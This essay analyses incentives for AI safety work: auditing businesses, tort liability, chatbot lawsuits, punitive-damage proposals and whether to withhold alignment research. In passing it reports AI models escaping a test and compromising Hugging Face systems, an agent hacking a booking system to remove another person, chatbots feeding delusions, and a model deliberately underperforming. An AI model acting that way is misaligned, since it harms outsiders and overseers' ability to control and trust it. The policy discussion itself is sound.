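If buyers want assurance, companies could specialise in selling it. *Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research* proposed businesses that audit AI models, arguing that charities could fund only a small share of promising projects and paid researchers far less than industry did. Donations can also stop suddenly, as they did when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022 after granting about $32 million to AI safety projects. A business with many customers depends less on any single funder,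 and it soon learns whether anyone finds its product useful.

Paying customers steer a safety company towards the failures those customers can see. An auditor hired by the lab it examines also has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. *Who Aligns the Alignment Researchers* raises the worry that safety organisations will drift into capabilities research because it attracts more funding, and cites OpenAI, which took a $10 billion investment from Microsoft.

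Some of these problems can be fixed. Buyers or insurers, rather than the labs, could pay the auditors. Researchers can also deliberately train models to deceive, and buyers could then compare detection products by how many of these models each one catches. A detector might still miss deception that arose by accident in a more capable model. For-profit companies therefore look most promising for work on data leaks and unreliable agents, while research on undetected deception will probably still need grants or a lab's own money.

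### Safety claims and cheaper rivals

Safety claims can also protect the companies that make them. Chinese developers offer cheaper open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and run themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that these models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American labs are calling for slower development just as the Chinese models undercut them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute fears that the companies will form a "safety cartel".

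Von Thun says many of the labs' views are "very genuinely held", and Loke believes the labs have safety concerns as well as commercial ones. A company can profit from a true warning, and open-weight models do carry a particular risk, because anyone can remove the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. But closed models cause harm too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

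The objection is therefore stronger against some rules than others. A rule that excludes models because they are Chinese or open-weight protects American labs however safe the rival is. One that sets the same limit on data leaks for every supplier gives a cheaper rival a way to qualify, although expensive tests would still favour large companies. Not all customers think closed models are safer, either. In Morning Consult's survey, 45% of managers at the largest companies said they were likely to move more of their AI use to open-source or self-hosted models within a year. Running a model in-house can keep confidential data from an outside supplier.

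## Working out what lawsuits and liability add

Customer demand gives companies little reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. But those people can sue, and a company that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to prevent it. In the US, most of the rules for these lawsuits come from tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation in civil courts whether or not they had a contract with the company.

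### The precaution formula

A company that cares only about money takes a precaution when:

cost of precaution < reduction in chance of harm × chance of having to pay × damages

Suppose monitoring an AI agent costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 3% to 1%. If the company would certainly have to pay for the accident, monitoring saves it $40 million a year on average (2% of $2 billion), so it buys the monitoring. If victims would win only one case in four, monitoring saves the company only $10 million a year on average, which is less than the monitoring costs, so it doesn't buy it. Society loses $20 million a year on average from that decision.

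Courts sometimes do a similar calculation to decide whether a defendant was careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1932 ruling against a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. An AI company therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals skipped the same test. The paper argues that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, already have some legal force for this reason.

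### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, but under strict liability it pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. US courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Product liability, which covers defective products, mixes the two standards in proportions that vary by state. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that courts had rarely decided whether software counts as a product, and had usually ruled that it doesn't unless it is part of a physical product.

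The liability standard affects how much alignment research a company has reason to fund. Suppose a company has taken all the known precautions and still has a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion accident. A $5 million research project would find a way to halve that chance. Under strict liability, the project saves the company $10 million on average, so it pays for itself. Under negligence, the company owes nothing for an accident that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented, so the project saves it nothing. Both standards give companies a reason to use existing precautions, but strict liability also gives them a reason to invent new ones, or to delay a release until someone else does.

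Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects US courts to apply a negligence standard to AI companies. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he doubts that judges who consider AI useful to society would hold its makers strictly liable under today's law. Under a negligence standard, plaintiffs would have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, which is hard while the industry is still working out what reasonable care involves. Calo thinks negligence can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

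His prediction fits what van der Merwe and colleagues say about the case law. Judges are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't apply that kind of strict liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. Product liability is the plaintiffs' best alternative. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the family in the best-known ChatGPT case argues that the chatbot is a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

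Under any liability standard, victims have to connect the harm to the company. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system helped the thief. An AI system's opacity matters less when the failure is obvious. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car ran a red light, a court could infer fault without examining the car's software.

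### The leading chatbot cases

The earliest of these cases was against Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards to keep him from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, and that the app responded poorly when he began expressing thoughts of self-harm. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

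In autumn 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the terms weren't available. The settlement compensates families but leaves no ruling on what care a chatbot company owes its users. Most strong tort claims end in settlement, which is one reason van der Merwe and colleagues expect the law to develop slowly.

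The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and coached him toward suicide (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its reply that November, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025) and blamed his "misuse" of the product.

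Raine's case is now one of a dozen that a San Francisco judge grouped together in February 2026 and paused until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion describing eight of the cases, five of which include wrongful-death claims. The plaintiffs in the group also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and worsened users' mental health. None of the cases seems to have reached a verdict.

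Two more suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Their estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing in state court and his in federal court. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt his estate's suit while hers went ahead, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Both estates claim strict liability as well as negligence, so the suits could test Calo's prediction. The Adams case matters most for people harmed by someone else's use of a product, as her estate alleges she was.

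Plaintiffs are still filing new cases. In October 2026, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's safeguards are insufficient. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, expects the suit to join the San Francisco group. In a separate group of suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argued in November that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about violent threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

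Plaintiffs have had some success against other technology companies. In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California state courts held social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Chatbot makers and their insurers have probably noticed, though a chatbot's answers may raise different legal questions from a social media feed.

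### Did the suits cause the safety features?

OpenAI announced several safety features after the Raines sued:

- **2 September 2025:** it promised parental controls and said it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer.
- **29 September 2025:** it launched the parental controls.
- **27 October 2025:** it reported that an update had cut poor responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.
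- **7 May 2026:** it began to offer Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name someone for OpenAI to notify if the user seems to be in danger.
- **13 July 2026:** it extended its alerts to parents to cover cases where it bans a teenager's account for violent activity.

Press reports often credit the lawsuit for changes at OpenAI. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, writes that the company made several changes "as a result of the lawsuit", but offers no evidence except that the changes came after it.

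Some of the work had started before the suit. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had introduced break reminders for long sessions and said it was developing tools to detect distress. Its post of 2 September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), says the work it describes was "already underway". OpenAI has a reason to say so, since it wouldn't want to seem to act only when it was sued. The earlier announcement supports the claim for distress detection, but doesn't show that parental controls were already planned.

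The timing of the announcements is better documented. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company had planned to share more after its next major update but was doing so early because of "recent heartbreaking cases". So public attention to these deaths brought at least one announcement forward. It's harder to say whether the suit did, because the deaths, the press coverage and the legal claim became prominent at the same time.

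Features that cost a company money are better evidence of outside pressure than features that help it sell. Parental controls may attract families, whereas Character.AI's limit on teenagers turned away existing users. According to a court notice summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company's records showed 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, at least 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. The company had little other reason to restrict about a tenth of its accounts, so it probably did so at least partly because of suits and investigations. But the states complained in the notice that the limit was voluntary, that it missed children who gave a false age, and that a buyer could reverse it.

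A court order is the only clear proof that a lawsuit caused a company to take a precaution. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked until 6 May, after his ex-girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order only prevented it from restoring access before then.

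For the rest, dated internal plans would help show what the suits added. If OpenAI had scheduled parental controls for September before it knew of the suit, the suit added nothing to them. If it had scheduled them for the following spring, the suit brought them forward by about six months. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over such documents, so we may get some answers if the cases go to trial. I suspect the suits sped up work already under way more often than they started new work.

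### When the damage exceeds the firm's worth

A firm cannot pay more than it is worth. A firm worth $800 billion that causes $5 trillion in damage can pay at most 16% of it. In the precaution formula, "damages" therefore means the actual damage or the firm's worth, whichever is smaller. A precaution that lowers the chance of this accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $5 billion to society but at most $800 million to the firm, so the firm would turn it down if it cost $1 billion.

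Character.AI has reached this limit on a much smaller scale. Investors once valued it at $2.5 billion. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it listed debts of $50 million to $100 million and assets in the same range, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*. It has since agreed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and to license technology to Disney for $20 million, subject to a judge's approval, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The deals total $44.7 million, less than the debts it listed, so families who win later may collect only part of their awards.

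The company blamed legal and regulatory trouble as well as operating problems, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Lawsuits can clearly hurt a small company. But once a company is close to bankruptcy, a further award costs its owners little, so the threat of one gives them little reason to spend money on safety. Plaintiffs can sometimes sue a richer defendant, as the families did with Google.

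Insurance raises the limit, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, says current liability policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million a life, a figure that US regulators use.

### Weil's punitive damages

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil proposes making AI companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's compensation, for AI accidents that could have gone much worse. A court would estimate the risk that the company would cause a disaster too large for it to pay for, and spread the expected cost over the smaller accidents that reach court. The more closely an accident resembled the possible disaster, the larger its share would be. Weil also wants courts or legislatures to apply strict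 liability to dangerous AI systems, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

In the interview, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion. With eight billion people alive, the second costs $80 billion, even without counting future generations. A company should therefore expect to pay $81 billion in punitive damages for deploying the system.

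The size of each award depends on how many small accidents the system is expected to cause. If it would cause 20 on average, each award has to include about $4 billion, which a large company could pay. If it has only a one in ten chance of causing a single small accident, that award has to include $810 billion, which a firm worth $800 billion couldn't pay, so the original problem comes back. The proposal works best for dangers that cause frequent small accidents first. An AI that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give courts no earlier accidents to penalize its developer for.

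US law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits their size relative to the victim's compensation. The Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more will be upheld. If the victims of a small accident receive $10 million, punitive damages would usually be limited to about $90 million, far less than $4 billion.

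Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, doubted that juries could calculate such numbers, especially when experts disagree so deeply about the risk. Weil replied that individual awards needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased overall, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. That is a reasonable answer to random error, but it works less well if most jurors find talk of extinction far-fetched, because every award would then be too low.

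The proposal is attractive mainly because nobody in government has to know how to make AI safe. A company that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to work that out, or to wait until somebody has. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that this flexibility is valuable, but they would probably choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one, partly because regulation can require precautions against harms that no company could pay for.

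### Caps on liability and the new EU rules

Legislators can also cap a company's liability below what it could pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. With a similar cap of $10 billion, the $800 billion firm would bear 0.2% of the cost of a $5 trillion disaster instead of 16%, and the value of the precaution to the firm would fall from $800 million to $10 million.

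A liability cap can still improve safety if companies have to earn it. Kierans and colleagues suggest that AI developers could receive a cap if they document their safety work thoroughly and a federal body certifies it. Whether this is a good policy depends on how demanding the certification is, because a company that only has to file paperwork would get the cap with almost no effort.

The European Union is moving the other way. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. If a defect causes harm, people can claim without proving that the maker was careless. The harm can be death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or the loss of personal data files. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective,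 or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

These rules should help families with claims like the Raines', but they cover less than strict liability could. Only individuals can claim, so a business whose systems an AI agent breaks into has to rely on other laws. In most cases, a maker can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would help a company whose model turned out to have hidden aims that no existing test could detect. The EU had planned a separate directive on AI liability, based partly on fault, but abandoned it in early 2025.

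### Whether fear of suits discourages safety research

A lawyer might advise a company not to look for dangers in its own products. If researchers find one and the company sells the product anyway, their report can help prove that the company was careless or even reckless. Plaintiffs already use what companies disclose. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI for allegedly making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the complaints cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, in which its models broke out of a test, and its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. Another company might conclude that it is safer to disclose less and avoid making such pledges.

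Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough records lower rather than raise a careful company's liability, because they show that it took reasonable care. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good documentation could reduce liability. As an example of the danger of not looking for problems, they describe Japan's nuclear industry, which practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while following formal safety procedures. Ignorance isn't a reliable defence, because failing to test can also be negligent.

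Both arguments can be right, depending on whether the company can fix what it finds. If researchers discover that a chatbot encourages delusions and the company retrains it, the report and the repair make a good defence. But if they discover that a model may be hiding its aims and nobody knows how to correct it, the company must either withdraw a profitable product or keep selling it with a written record that it knew of the risk. Fear of lawsuits therefore most discourages alignment research into problems that have no solution yet. It has little effect on capabilities research, because a paper on faster training is unlikely to prove that anyone was careless.

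Lawyers' caution could cause the same imbalance as worried researchers withholding their work. If it stops 10% of alignment projects and 1% of capabilities projects, alignment loses ten times as large a share of its research, even though nobody involved was trying to slow AI down.

The actual figures could be much smaller. OpenAI was facing about a dozen lawsuits when it publicly admitted it would probably fail to catch deliberate underperformance by GPT-6 Astra, so legal risk didn't keep that finding secret. But publications can't show which projects a company never started. Interviews with researchers who have left, or records of projects that lawyers reviewed, would be better evidence.

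The legal risk of researching dangers also depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for an accident whether or not it knew of the danger, so research can help it prevent the accident while adding little to the compensation it owes. Knowing of the danger is a greater legal risk under negligence, and greater still when punitive damages depend on recklessness. Weil's scheme would reduce this risk by removing the need to prove recklessness.

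### Which alignment problems liability reaches

Liability gives companies the most reason to work on failures that harm an identifiable victim and leave a record. One example is sycophancy toward a delusional user, because the saved conversation can show what the model wrote. Another is an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, because the victim can often trace the intrusion and prove a financial loss. Iowa's suit against OpenAI already includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Both failures are alignment problems, and customer demand does little to protect the victims of break-ins because they are outsiders.

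Some failures are too small to sue over. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. That behaviour is worrying in a system with access to more important things. But the person who lost the place almost certainly wouldn't sue, because the damages wouldn't justify a lawyer's fee and they may never learn what happened. A regulator could still act on such a case.

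Liability also gives companies little reason to fund research on deception that hasn't yet hurt anyone, or theory about systems that nobody has built. There is no victim, and no court could name a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. Even if the research would prevent a catastrophe, the company can't save more by funding it than the company is worth, because that is the most it could lose. A rival may also use the published result for free before the company benefits from it.

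If a worried researcher refuses a job improving how chatbots respond to people in distress, a company facing a dozen lawsuits will hire someone else. It has much less legal reason to replace a researcher who stops studying hidden deception, so such research still depends mostly on grants, regulation or the company's own concern about the danger.

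## Calculating what withheld research costs each side

An alignment researcher with a new result can publish it, show it to a few trusted colleagues or tell nobody. Publishing lets other alignment researchers build on the result and find its mistakes, but it may also help the much larger number of people who work on capabilities. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on which field's progress it would reduce by a larger share.

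### The argument over Leake's post

Tamsin Leake (2024) took the strictest position in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, wanting nearly all ideas about AI to stay in private conversations between alignment researchers who trust one another. Leake argued that building a superintelligence is easier than aligning one, and that far more people with far more money are trying to build one, so a published idea will usually help those builders more than alignment researchers. Leake applied this even to minor ideas and ones already in circulation, because drawing attention to an idea spreads it further. Leake admitted that no system for private sharing existed and told people to keep their work to themselves. In the comments, Leake made an exception for research on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it goals, though some of that might backfire too.

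Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that he thought more than ten times as many people were working on capabilities as on safety. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, and was as good at it as the people already there, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10%. If they all stopped publishing instead, and this made them half as productive, safety research would slow down by 50%. The 50% was only an assumption, but the true figure would have to be much lower for withholding research to make sense.

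Someone objected that safety research can help capabilities disproportionately, as when RLHF turned text predictors into a product. Greenblatt accepted that this was possible in principle, but it would require safety researchers to be better at advancing capabilities than people who were trying to, and he doubted that they were. He thought people worried about safety had brought powerful AI closer mainly by working on capabilities directly.

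Other commenters disagreed about how much the labs would learn from published alignment work. Leo Gao wrote that it is hard to think of anything that helps capabilities much, and harder to persuade anyone that it works. Labs already have more ideas than they can test, he argued, so they ignore most that lack strong experiments or a famous name. Lawrence Chan agreed, and added that running the experiments is most of the work in capabilities research. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended part of Leake's case, arguing that research that makes AI more profitable attracts investment even if no capabilities researcher reads it.

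### The break-even formula

None of the commenters wrote their comparison as a formula, so this report extends Greenblatt's argument with the one below. It uses the effort ratio R, the spillover weight k, the share w of spillover that withholding stops, and the share d by which withholding slows alignment.

1. Count alignment effort as 1 unit a year, which makes capabilities effort R units. With open publication, capabilities progress is R + k units a year, because alignment work adds k.
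2. Withholding removes w × k of those units. Capabilities progress therefore slows by the share s = w × k ÷ (R + k).
3. Reaching any fixed level of capability now takes 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as long.
4. Alignment researchers have that extra time but work at only 1 − d of their former speed. By the time AI reaches the fixed level, they have done (1 − d) ÷ (1 − s) times as much as they would have done with open publication.
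5. This is greater than 1 only if d is smaller than s.

So alignment gets further before AI reaches a given level of capability only if:

d < w × k ÷ (R + k)

The table gives the largest loss that alignment can accept if withholding stops all spillover (w = 1).

| | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| R = 10 | 9% | 50% |
| R = 100 | 1% | 9% |

With R at 10 and k at 1, alignment research supplies one-eleventh of all capabilities progress. If withholding the research removes that contribution, a ten-year wait for some dangerous level of AI becomes eleven years. Alignment research then makes more progress before AI reaches that level, provided that withholding slows alignment research by less than 9%.

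If R and k are both 10, alignment research supplies half of all capabilities progress. If alignment researchers withheld all their research, capabilities would take twice as long to reach a given level. They could therefore work at any speed above half their current one and still make more alignment progress before that point than they would by publishing.

If R is 100 and k is 1, the ten-year wait grows by only about five weeks. A loss of more than 1% cancels the benefit.

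With R at 100 and k at 10, each alignment researcher contributes as much to capabilities as ten capabilities specialists. But there are a hundred specialists for each alignment researcher, so alignment again supplies one-eleventh of capabilities progress and the limit is again 9%.

With the 50% loss Greenblatt supposes, withholding research breaks even only in the case where R and k are both 10. If k is 1, withholding means alignment researchers do 55% of the work they would otherwise have done.

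The earlier estimates of R and k mostly give low limits. With R at 23 and k at 0.5, the top of the range for interpretability, the limit is about 2%, or roughly one week of each researcher's year. Researchers would almost certainly lose more time than that without access to other people's papers. For work like RLHF, a k of 3 gives a limit of 12%, and a k of 15, for a major success, gives 39%. Withholding all research therefore looks like a mistake, but withholding an unusually useful training method might not be.

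### Testing the assumptions

The figures in the table hold only if private research stays private, which is unlikely. One commenter under Leake's post argued that a community large enough to compete with the labs would be large enough for them to infiltrate, and that if it were divided into cells, its members would communicate too little to solve anything. The same person proposed a forum that records who reads each post and alerts moderators when someone reads too many, but a leaker could still pass on screenshots. Many alignment researchers also work at labs, where the training team can learn of results that were never published. If half of the spillover continues, every figure in the table halves, while alignment researchers without access still lose the whole benefit of reading the work.

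Each extra researcher also adds less as a field grows more crowded. Paul Christiano guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up capabilities progress by only about 3%, partly because computing power matters so much. On that guess, the 9% for R = 10 and k = 1 falls to about 3%.

Growth also lowers the break-even loss. Suppose technical safety research grows by 21% a year and capabilities research by 35%, as estimated earlier, and silence removes 9% of capabilities progress throughout. A growing field soon makes up lost ground, so silence lengthens a ten-year wait by about three months instead of a year. There are more alignment researchers in those last months than at any earlier time, which helps, but the break-even loss still falls from 9% to about 6%.

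Extra time before powerful AI also helps people pass laws, improve security and prepare in other ways, and this work doesn't slow down when alignment researchers stop publishing. Counting it greatly strengthens the case for withholding research. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* quotes a model in which Christiano took account of this. He guessed that people working on existential safety were 1% or 10% of AI researchers, and that their work sped up capabilities a tenth as much as if they had aimed to do so. He also guessed that bringing powerful AI forward by a month did ten times as much harm as an extra month of safety progress did good. Multiplying these three numbers gives the share of safety progress worth giving up to avoid all spillover, which is 1% or 10% depending on the first guess.

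The break-even formula can include Christiano's last number. If alignment research is one of C equally valuable kinds of preparation, silence slows one of them but gives all of them more time, and the limit becomes:

d < C × w × k ÷ (R + k)

Setting C to 10 raises the 2% for interpretability to 21% and the 9% in the table to 91%. Nothing else in the calculation changes the answer as much. But a C of 10 means the rest of the world does nine times as much useful preparation as alignment researchers do. Christiano thought C had been far lower in the past and would rise as more people responded to AI. Even with his guess, he opposed a general policy of avoiding safety work that helps capabilities. He would rather have ten units of safety progress with one unit of capabilities progress than one unit of safety progress with none.

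### Work that takes years however many people join

The formula treats all alignment work as interchangeable, but Nate Soares's toy model, described earlier, includes four lines of research that each take 25 years however many people join. He has in mind the kind of thinking that produced general relativity. He argues that fields often grow up around slightly mistaken concepts, and that finding better ones takes a new generation trained in those concepts but not attached to them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, hiring thousands of people in the last five years won't help.

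This can make a short delay far more valuable than the formula implies. Suppose AGI is 24 years away, so the four lines of research will finish a year too late. If silence slows capabilities by 5%, AGI is 25.3 years away and the four lines finish with about three months to spare. If silence also makes the easily divided work 30% slower, a ten-year job would take about fourteen years and still finish in time. Under the formula, a 5% delay would not have justified a 30% loss.

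The example works only if withholding results doesn't slow the 25-year lines of research. If they go 2% slower because researchers can't read one another's work, they take 25.5 years and miss the deadline anyway. Soares imagines a theorist retreating to a "mountain lair" for a few years, and that kind of work could mostly continue under a ban on publishing. But his new generation has to learn the old concepts from somebody. Soares wants more people to do theoretical work, as long as they don't publish large advances that are especially likely to bring AGI closer.

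### Holding back an idea until others publish it

Steven Byrnes keeps some ideas to himself until somebody else publishes them. He explains why in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, where the endgame is the period when people are already working with AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose he knows X, a key ingredient for building AGI, and another researcher could use X to work out Y, an idea for alignment. Byrnes would still keep X to himself, because somebody will publish it sooner or later, the researcher can work out Y then, and there are plenty of useful alignment projects to do in the meantime. If DeepMind discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can work out Y, and the company will have more time for safety because its competitors don't know X.

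The sooner others would publish X, the smaller both the benefit and the harm of withholding it. If they would publish it in a month, capabilities researchers lose at most a month's use of X, and Y is delayed by a month too. Which side gains depends on how badly each field needs X, not on the length of the wait. Byrnes's example favours withholding X because capabilities researchers can't build AGI without it, while alignment researchers have other work to do. If most alignment projects needed an idea and few capabilities projects did, that would favour publishing it, even if someone else were about to.

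The commenter Lone Pine objected that nobody can solve an engineering problem without being free to talk about it, so alignment researchers might do better to work as if the endgame had already begun. Byrnes again replied that alignment researchers have enough to do now. He compared bringing the endgame forward to having them all hibernate for some years before resuming work.

Another commenter worried that delay lets less careful companies catch up. If three labs lead today and one is focused on safety, perhaps a third of the research AI does in the endgame will concern safety. In two years there might be eight leading labs, and the share might fall to an eighth. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how waiting could raise R as well as buy time. This is a problem for any policy of delay, though holding back X also makes it harder for the other labs to catch up.

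### What a quiet field loses

Estimating d by counting withheld papers leaves out how withholding research affects who joins the field and how many mistakes go uncorrected. These losses may be larger than the loss of the papers themselves.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has observed that newcomers tend to "wildly overthink the harms of publishing", become anxious and leave. He was commenting on *The Security Mindset*, which urged researchers to check every publication for dangers. Its author, who was new to the field, later added a note agreeing with him. The author wrote that they had been too inexperienced to judge which research was dangerous, and that trying to avoid advancing capabilities even slightly had held back their own progress. Another commenter worried a great deal about alignment research speeding up AI, but agreed with Nanda because a first project is very unlikely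 to make a difference.

Newcomers also need publications to get hired. Under Leake's post, a commenter called esme asked how people could establish themselves as researchers if they published nothing. If withholding research slowed recruitment enough to cut the growth of technical safety research from 21% a year to 18%, the field would be 12% smaller after five years than it would otherwise have been. That loss alone is more than the 9% limit for R = 10 and k = 1.

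Alignment researchers also depend more on criticism from others than capabilities researchers do because, as Chan pointed out, experiments catch fewer of their mistakes. Chan recommended that they work in small, high-trust groups, share everything within the group, and think about side effects before releasing anything more widely. This preserves some of the criticism, though colleagues who share an approach may also miss the same mistakes.

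### Earlier theories of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that AI would advance only modestly faster if developers shared more of their code and findings. He thought safety research would gain less than other AI research, because safety researchers were likely to share their work anyway. Bostrom was considering a change across the whole of AI. If capabilities researchers became more secretive too, they could easily lose more than alignment researchers would. But Leake's proposal would change the behaviour only of people who worry about AI.

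Bostrom was more concerned that openness makes the race closer. Suppose a method for controlling an AI takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can take those six months and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind somebody less careful. The break-even formula doesn't include this effect. Withholding a result could be worthwhile if it keeps a careful lab ahead, even if it doesn't delay AI. But an independent researcher who tells nobody also withholds the result from the careful lab.

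Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't reveal too much about other things. That reservation is about spillover, so he in effect favoured publishing alignment work with a low k. He also thought outsiders would help safety more than capabilities, since developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about what it can do. These views put him closer to Greenblatt than to Leake. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes a change of mind in favour of openness, because the race Bostrom feared is largely happening anyway.

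In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) studied the related question of whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to stop them. AI researchers had been borrowing their answer from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and then tell the public. This works because the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. Many of the weaknesses that AI exploits are social and harder to patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't just stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

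They ask what attackers and defenders would have discovered without the publication, whether each can use it, and whether a good defence exists and will spread. Publication most helps people who can apply a result but could not discover it themselves, which they call the "Goldilocks zone". They focus on deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends the analysis to careless use. Attackers could then include a lab that uses an alignment result to build a stronger system and ignores the precautions that came with it. The leading labs could discover many such results themselves, so the labs just behind them may gain the most from publication. That would narrow the lead that Bostrom wanted careful developers to have.

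A solution to an alignment problem spreads differently from a software patch. Only a handful of companies have to adopt it, which makes it easier to spread. But each company has to choose to adopt it, and some solutions make products slower or more expensive.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. Suppose ten groups each reach the same result, one month apart. The first group can say that its paper brings the result forward by only a month, but if all ten groups withhold the result, the delay is more than nine months. A value of k based on one group's head start therefore understates what a shared policy could achieve. Byrnes also expects somebody else to publish, but he uses this as a reason to wait. If the whole field followed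 his rule, nobody would publish X. He might accept that, but researchers who were waiting for X would never get to work on Y.

### Deciding on one paper

A field-wide average is a poor guide to a particular paper, because most papers do nothing for capabilities and a few do a lot. The same reasoning gives a simpler test for a single paper. Withholding it makes sense only if publishing it would save capabilities research more than about R times as many researcher-years as it would save alignment research. If R is 23, for example, one researcher-year is 23 times as large a share of alignment research as of capabilities research. Allowing for other kinds of preparation changes the threshold to about R divided by C.

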